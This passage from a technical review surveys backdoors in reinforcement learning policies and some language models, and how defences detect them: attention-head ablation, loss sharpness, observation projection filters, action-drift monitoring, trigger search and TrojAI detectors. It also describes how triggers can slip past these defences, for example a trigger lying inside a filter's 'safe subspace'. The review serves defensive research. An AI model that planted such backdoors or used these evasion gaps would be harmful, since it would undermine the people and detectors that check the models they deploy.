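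SAM had the opposite effect in image classifiers, where Zhu and colleagues used it to remove backdoors. Across ten attacks, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images reduced the average attack success rate from 96 to 39 per cent, while fine-tuning with a form of SAM reduced it to 2.5 per cent. Their version makes larger temporary changes to larger weights, which in these networks tended to belong to backdoor neurons. The outcomes probably differ because the fine-tuning images contained no triggers, so nothing reinforced the backdoor, whereas the attackers in *Angel or Demon* kept supplying triggered steps.

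All these results also include many backdoors that barely worked, and averages over such cases are weak evidence of where a working backdoor is located. In the hopping task without any of the seven methods, TrojDRL achieved a success rate of 0.785, but the agent's normal performance was only 0.023, so it could barely hop. In the running task, the same attack never succeeded. One trigger in the landing task sets the left leg's contact sensor to 0, which is also its ordinary reading until the leg touches the ground. An agent cannot take the target action every time it gets that reading and still fly normally.

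Backdoors implanted while the agent was first learning were more reliable, with average success rates of 0.60 to 0.70 in the three groups of tasks. The training methods also affected these backdoors less. Layer normalisation produced the largest average change in attack success, a fall of 8.84 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest that normal and backdoored behaviour develop together in this case, whereas a finished agent has larger weights and established behaviour, which make a backdoor harder to add.

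### Few components can still be shared ones

*Angel or Demon* contrasts sparse, separate pathways with dense, shared ones. This combines two different properties, how many neurons carry a backdoor and how much the normal task also relies on those neurons. A backdoor could depend on only five neurons that the normal task also depends on.

Language models show this combination too. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Latin triggers like those in *LLM Forensics*, which switch the output from English to French or German. The study covered three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and examined their attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

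To find the heads that respond to the trigger, they ran each model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger. They then replaced one head's activation with its average from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word of the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they did the same with English and foreign-language text, without any trigger. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each search and compared the two lists:

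overlap = number of heads on both lists / number of heads on at least one list

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French, an overlap of 5/15 = 0.33, and six for German, an overlap of 6/14 = 0.43. Across all three models, the overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while random lists would average less than 0.01. The trigger therefore acts partly through heads that the model already uses to choose a language.

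Ablating the shared heads damaged the model's predictions of German text both with and without the trigger, as expected if the heads serve both purposes. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

Attackers can also add a backdoor to a finished language model, and ablating a few attention heads can again be enough to disable it. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. Ablating about 3 per cent of the attention heads then cut the attack success rate by more than 90 per cent. These heads may also have other uses, so the small number does not show that they serve only the backdoor.

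The comparison with policies is only an analogy, since attention heads are much larger units than neurons and switching languages is a harmless skill that the models already had. But a backdoor in a policy could have its own neurons for recognising the trigger and reuse ordinary ones to produce the target action, because that action is usually also an ordinary move. In the language models, information about the trigger formed within the first quarter of the layers, and several of the shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model were in much later layers. An experimenter could test for the same arrangement in a policy by computing the normalised dot product separately for each layer. If the arrangement were present, the gradients of triggered states would be close to orthogonal to those of normal states with other actions in every layer. In the last layers, they would align with the gradients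 of normal states with the target action.

### A sharper loss landscape

Training on a backdoor also changed the shape of the loss. Ma and colleagues measure sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. In the two-weight example, the loss ½(10x² + y²) has eigenvalues of 10 and 1, so its sharpness is 10. For a real network, they start with a random direction and repeatedly multiply it by the Hessian and rescale it, which gradually turns it towards the direction of strongest curvature.

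The range of sharpness values was 635 per cent wider during backdoor attacks than in ordinary training, and the range of weight sizes was 99 per cent wider. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that triggered steps are rare and carry large rewards, which forces abrupt, local changes in the weights. They propose that a defender could monitor sharpness during training and investigate sudden spikes or drops.

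They caution that sharpness varies too much between tasks for a single alarm threshold to work. With one backdoor, the values ranged from about −25,800 to 36,400 in the running task, but only from −1.7 to 2.7 in the hopping task. (Values can be negative because the procedure finds the strongest curvature in either direction, including downwards.) They also warn that false alarms are likely because the harmless causes of unusual sharpness are poorly understood.

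Lyle and colleagues trained a network without a backdoor on changing targets and compared it with a copy whose weights moved by random steps of the same size. Gradient-based training produced a more sharply curved loss than the random steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also learns from changing targets, so its loss may sharpen without any attack, and a backdoor test based on sharpness could give a false alarm.

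Sharpness can also miss a backdoor. SAM reduced the sharpness of backdoored agents to an average of 2.11 per cent of its usual level, yet in the robotic tasks these agents had stronger backdoors than those trained with any other single method. The study's measurements also come from training on data that included the trigger, whereas a defender who downloads a finished policy may have only clean observations. The Hessian describes the loss on particular observations, so clean ones may not reveal curvature that only triggered ones produce.

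## What detectors find without reading activations

A defender can also look for a backdoor without reading activations, by examining the policy's inputs, its behaviour, or how it differs from many other policies. These methods don't identify individual neurons, but their results are still relevant to where a backdoor is located, because a method that recognises a backdoored policy without its trigger must be responding to something that is also present in ordinary operation.

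### Filtering the observation

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the trigger before the observation reaches the policy. The defender runs the policy in a clean environment and saves a sample of observations, each a list of D numbers. An eigendecomposition of their covariance matrix gives D directions u₁, u₂, … u_D, ordered by how much the clean observations vary along them. The defender keeps the first d directions, which span the "safe subspace". From then on, the policy receives the projection of each observation s′ onto that subspace:

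projected observation = Σᵢ₌₁ᵈ uᵢ (uᵢ · s′)

Any part of s′ that lies along a discarded direction disappears. The policy's weights do not change, and the defender needs no information about the trigger.

Bharti and colleagues assume that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. They then prove that the filtered policy's return, with the trigger present, falls short of the best possible return by at most

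L / (1 − γ)² × √(Σᵢ₌d₊₁ᴰ λᵢ) + ε

Here L limits how fast the action probabilities can change with the observation, γ is the discount on later rewards, λᵢ is the variation of clean observations along direction i, and ε is an error that shrinks as the defender collects more samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, while the factor L / (1 − γ)² is 10,000 × L. So the guarantee is useful only if clean observations hardly vary along the discarded directions.

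This condition held in their experiments. One policy played Boxing using 32 bytes of the game's memory as input, and its trigger changed an unused byte from 0, its constant value in clean play, to 255. At most 24 clean samples were enough to restore normal scores. The other policy played Breakout using four stacked screens, a total of 28,224 numbers. Its trigger was a white square in the top left, which made it stop moving. Bharti and colleagues describe the square as 6×6 pixels, while Vyas and colleagues describe it as 3×3. With tens of thousands of samples and about 20,000 directions kept, the filtered policy played normally again.

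Vyas and colleagues repeated the Breakout test with their missing-tile trigger. The filter still removed the white square, but it did not improve the agent's score with the missing tile at any sample size. Changing the number of kept directions also made little difference, apart from a slight rise in score when more than 25,000 were kept.

The filter failed because tiles disappear in ordinary play, so the safe subspace includes variation in the tile pixels. A made-up screen of three pixels shows how an impossible arrangement can still get through. The first pixel is a corner that is always black, and the other two are a lower and an upper tile. If the ball always removes the lower tile first, the only clean screens are (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). A white corner turns the first of these into (1, 1, 1), and the projection restores (0, 1, 1). But if the trigger is a missing upper tile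 above an intact lower one, (0, 1, 0), the projection leaves it unchanged. This screen never occurs in play, but the safe subspace contains every linear combination of clean screens, and (0, 1, 0) equals (0, 1, 1) minus (0, 0, 1).

A working backdoor has to turn that small gap into a different action, so the gap's effect must grow somewhere between the input and the output. This is a good reason to expect activations to reveal what the filter misses. Vyas and colleagues ran their quantile detector in LavaWorld and the filter in Breakout, so they did not test this expectation directly.

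*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the projection to policies that control mobile phone networks and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean samples, but it also assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the directions the projection discards. Collecting more clean data doesn't help against a trigger inside the safe subspace.

The filter may also damage normal play. Yu and colleagues included it as a baseline in their BehaviorGuard study, with these average scores:

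| Game | No trigger, no filter | No trigger, filter | Trigger, no filter | Trigger, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

With the filter, the policies lost about half their score when no trigger was present, whereas Bharti and colleagues had reported full recovery. The number of samples may explain the difference. When Yu and colleagues timed the filter, they gave it ten clean episodes of up to 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 screens, while Bharti and colleagues used up to 36,864. If the main test used the same ten episodes, the filter probably discarded directions that the policy needed.

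### Monitoring the actions

BehaviorGuard monitors only the policy's action probabilities. In clean runs, the defender records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each action's probability. At step t, with current probabilities pₜ,ₖ, the drift score is

driftₜ = ½ Σₖ ( (pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε) )²

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a whole run, the detector combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift score is rare, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95 per cent quantile of clean runs.

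Suppose a policy chooses between left, stay and right with average probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary step with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a drift of 0.75. If a trigger makes the policy almost certain to stay, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the drift is 6.3.

The score works less well for a policy that is always certain. If the averages stay the same but the policy gives one action a probability of 1 at every step, the standard deviations rise to 0.46, 0.49 and 0.46. An ordinary move to the left then has a drift of 1.7, while a triggered "stay" has only 1.2, because staying is the most common action. The score compares each action with its average over all situations, regardless of whether the action suits the current one. The measure of rarity may not help, since it uses the run itself to estimate how common each drift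 value is, and a policy that stays at every step produces the same value throughout.

Despite this weakness, Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.90 in each of four Atari games. For two-player contests they added a measure of how abruptly the distribution of drift changes, and tested the detector on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game:

| Contest | AUC, drift and rarity only | AUC, full detector | Triggered episodes detected with 1% false alarms |
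|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 | 0.98 | 92% |
| Sumo Humans | 0.80 | 0.96 | 88% |
| Run To Goal Ants | 0.82 | 0.97 | 90% |

These AUCs are close to the quantile detector's 0.96 to 0.98 in LavaWorld, but the games, triggers and policies all differ. Yu and colleagues discuss the activation detector as related work but do not use it as a baseline. Their closest comparison with an activation-based method is with BIRD, which uses activations to choose the neurons it resets, but they compare only how well the defended policies play.

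If the drift stays high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard also replaces the policy's action, half the time, with the most common action at that step in clean runs. In Breakout with the trigger present, this raised the average score from 33 to 518, above the 445 of normal play. The result is surprising because the replacement depends only on the number of steps played, not on what is on the screen. A fixed list of moves should work only if the game unfolds in nearly the same way each time. Playing the whole list without the policy would show how much of the recovery comes from the list alone.

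### Does a backdoored policy drift without its trigger?

Yu and colleagues claim that a backdoored policy's action probabilities shift even when no trigger is present, because they must be biased for the backdoor to activate reliably. If so, a defender could recognise a backdoored policy just from its behaviour without the trigger.

As evidence, Yu and colleagues compared drift scores for clean and backdoored policies in two games. The backdoored policies' scores were more spread out than the clean policy's in Breakout but more concentrated in the sumo contest. They treat both as signs of a backdoor, but a defender would need to know in advance whether to look for a wider or narrower spread.

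A network can respond to a trigger without changing its behaviour elsewhere, as InfrectroRL's silent pathway does, so the argument that a shift must occur is not convincing. The study itself defines a backdoored policy as one that must have nearly normal action probabilities on clean observations, and when describing the detector it calls the policy "indistinguishable from a clean model on benign inputs". A real shift would therefore be a side effect of particular training methods, which is plausible for TrojDRL because it trains the target action repeatedly.

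A defender who has only the suspect policy would have trouble measuring such a shift, because the means and standard deviations would come from that policy's own clean runs and would already include any permanent bias. Measuring the shift requires a clean policy for the same task, and preferably many, because clean policies trained from different random seeds also choose actions with different frequencies. The shift is evidence of a backdoor only if it is larger than those differences.

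### Searching for a trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* tests a policy by trying to make it fail. The defender needs a simulator but no access to the network's weights or activations. For a trigger that consists of an opponent's behaviour, the method looks for the opponent's actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise the victim's total reward:

maximise over a₁, …, a_T: E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (−rₜ) ]

where rₜ is the victim's reward at step t. Monte Carlo tree search treats each possible action as a branch, simulates what follows, and spends more simulations on branches where the victim does badly. The method then replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause failure. During use, it watches for the sequences it has found and plans a safer action when one appears.

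The search found triggers in over 99 per cent of tests with humanoid bodies. In a simulated phone network with well-hidden triggers, its success rate was more than 61 percentage points above earlier methods. In humanoid contests, the replanning raised the victim's win rate from 35 to 53 per cent.

An earlier method, PolicyCleanse, trains an opponent for the same purpose. Guo and colleagues reward this opponent when the victim loses reward, then make it stand still for 50 steps while they add up the victim's rewards. The wait matters because a malicious action can look harmless at first. In one of Bharti and colleagues' examples, the triggered action earns a reward of 1 immediately but gives up later rewards worth 99 if the discount factor γ is 0.99.

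Both searches can miss a trigger they never try, or one whose action reduces reward only slightly. They can also find a weakness that nobody planted. Ashcraft and colleagues cite research in which opponents defeated ordinary agents simply by behaving unusually. A sequence that makes a policy fail is therefore dangerous to the user, but it is not proof of a backdoor.

### Comparing many agents

The LavaWorld recordings came from one backdoored agent. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, produced collections of clean and backdoored networks, including reinforcement learning agents. Research teams developed detectors on labelled networks, and the programme tested the detectors on hidden ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

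Ashcraft and colleagues built the agents in four environments:

| Environment | Ordinary task | Trigger | Behaviour with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Reach a goal through a gap in a line of lava | A constant added to, or multiplied with, every number in the observation | Enter the lava |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Reach a goal among scattered lava squares | Five lava squares in a cross | Enter a square of the cross |
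| Colorful Memory | Remember an object and later turn towards its match | A pattern of wall colours | Turn towards the wrong object |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Drive a wheeled robot to a target and avoid an obstacle | Other moving objects flank or follow the robot | Drive to the obstacle |

The first environment has almost the same name as the one Vyas and colleagues used, but its trigger is an altered sensor signal that the game would never produce. The other three triggers are in-distribution.

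Ashcraft and colleagues analysed 119 clean and 119 backdoored LavaWorld agents of two designs. The backdoored agents reached the goal in 98 to 99 per cent of episodes without the trigger and entered the lava in 98 per cent of episodes with it. These figures exclude the many training runs in which agents failed to learn the intended behaviour.

Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, used the collections to recognise backdoored agents from clean observations. Their method measures how sensitive the agent's outputs are to each part of the observation:

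Jₖⱼ = ∂zₖ / ∂sⱼ

Here sⱼ is one number in the observation, and zₖ is either the score of an action or the agent's estimate of future reward. If sⱼ represents lava ahead, zₖ is the score of "forward", and J is −2, then increasing sⱼ by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.2. The method computes J for many clean observations, adds a measure of how uncertain the agent's choices are, and passes both to a second network, which was trained on labelled agents to estimate whether an agent has a backdoor.

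In one example from Reese and colleagues, lava ahead counts against moving forward in the clean agent, which shows up as negative values that the backdoored agent lacks. The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in Randomized LavaWorld, where the trigger is completely different.

The detector generalised well across triggers, but the malicious behaviour was the same in both environments. Both attacks rewarded the agent for entering lava, so the detector may have learned to recognise agents that are less averse to lava. It could fail on a backdoor that makes the agent stand still. The detector also uses the sensitivity of the reward estimate. The altered rewards affect this estimate directly, but the agent does not use it to choose actions after training. Testing the detector on action scores alone would show how much of the signal comes from the part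 of the network that causes the behaviour.

Another TrojAI team detected backdoored agents from their weights alone. It summarised each layer with statistics such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, and trained a standard classifier on these summaries. The classifier's AUC was 0.99 in the first reinforcement learning round and 0.95 in the second, but only 0.75 in an object detection round with much larger networks.

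These results fit the finding by Ma and colleagues that backdoor training enlarges some weights, though the results don't show how many weights changed. Longer training could also contribute, because weights tend to grow during training. Ashcraft and colleagues stopped training a clean agent when it reached the goal often enough, but a backdoored agent also had to enter the lava reliably when the trigger was present, so the backdoored agents probably trained for longer. If the TrojAI rounds used the same rule, a classifier could partly be measuring how long each agent had trained. Clean agents trained for as many steps as the backdoored ones would be a better comparison.

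Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker can adjust the weights to avoid detection, and that a classifier needs a large, varied collection of labelled networks. The classifier also outputs only a probability, without identifying a trigger or providing other direct evidence that someone tampered with the network.

### What the results say about neurons

The sensitivity results reveal information about trained backdoors that clean performance tests cannot. Cao and colleagues proved for classifiers that backdoor neurons that are inactive on clean inputs do not affect the gradients on those inputs. The detector would therefore probably miss an InfrectroRL backdoor, unless the edit had also damaged neurons used in normal play.

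The detector recognised the TrojAI agents, so their training must have changed parts of the network that are active in clean play. The backdoor may use some of those parts, or the altered rewards may have changed them as a side effect. Either way, a search confined to silent neurons would miss some of the changes that backdoor training made to these agents.

This partly supports the idea that a backdoored policy differs from a clean one even without its trigger, but it does not confirm that the action probabilities drift, because two policies can choose the same actions and still have different sensitivities. For example, if one policy scores an action as 2s and another always scores it as 2, the scores match when s is 1, but their sensitivities to s are 2 and 0.

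In Colorful Memory, activations could reveal something that the current observation and action do not. The agent passes the coloured walls that form the trigger before it reaches the junction, so the trigger is out of view when it chooses a side, and turning left or right is an ordinary action. Only the network's memory can still contain information about the trigger. Recording that memory at the junction, in pairs of episodes that differ only in the earlier wall colours, would directly test what reading activations adds.

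The methods also answer different questions, so their accuracies are not interchangeable:

| Method | What it reads | Is the policy backdoored? | Is the trigger present now? | Which neurons carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | Observations | No | No, it removes some triggers without identifying them | No |
| BehaviorGuard (Yu and colleagues) | Action probabilities | Doubtful without the trigger | Yes, if the actions look unusual | No |
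| *Plan2Cleanse* | Actions and rewards in a simulator | Suggests so if it finds a trigger | Yes, for triggers it has found | No |
| Sensitivity (Acharya and colleagues) | Gradients on clean observations | Yes, given labelled agents | No | No |
| Weight statistics (Reese and colleagues) | Weights | Yes, given labelled agents | No | No |
| Quantile detector (Vyas and colleagues) | Activations | No | Yes, if the activations look unusual | No, only which neurons are outside their usual range |
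| Activation patching | Activations, which it also changes | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, given the trigger |

Activation patching needs a trigger, which most defenders don't have, but a search such as *Plan2Cleanse* could find one. The experimenter would then patch activations between two matched runs, one with the discovered sequence and one with a harmless sequence. Repeating this with a clean agent would help distinguish a planted pathway from an ordinary weakness that the search found.
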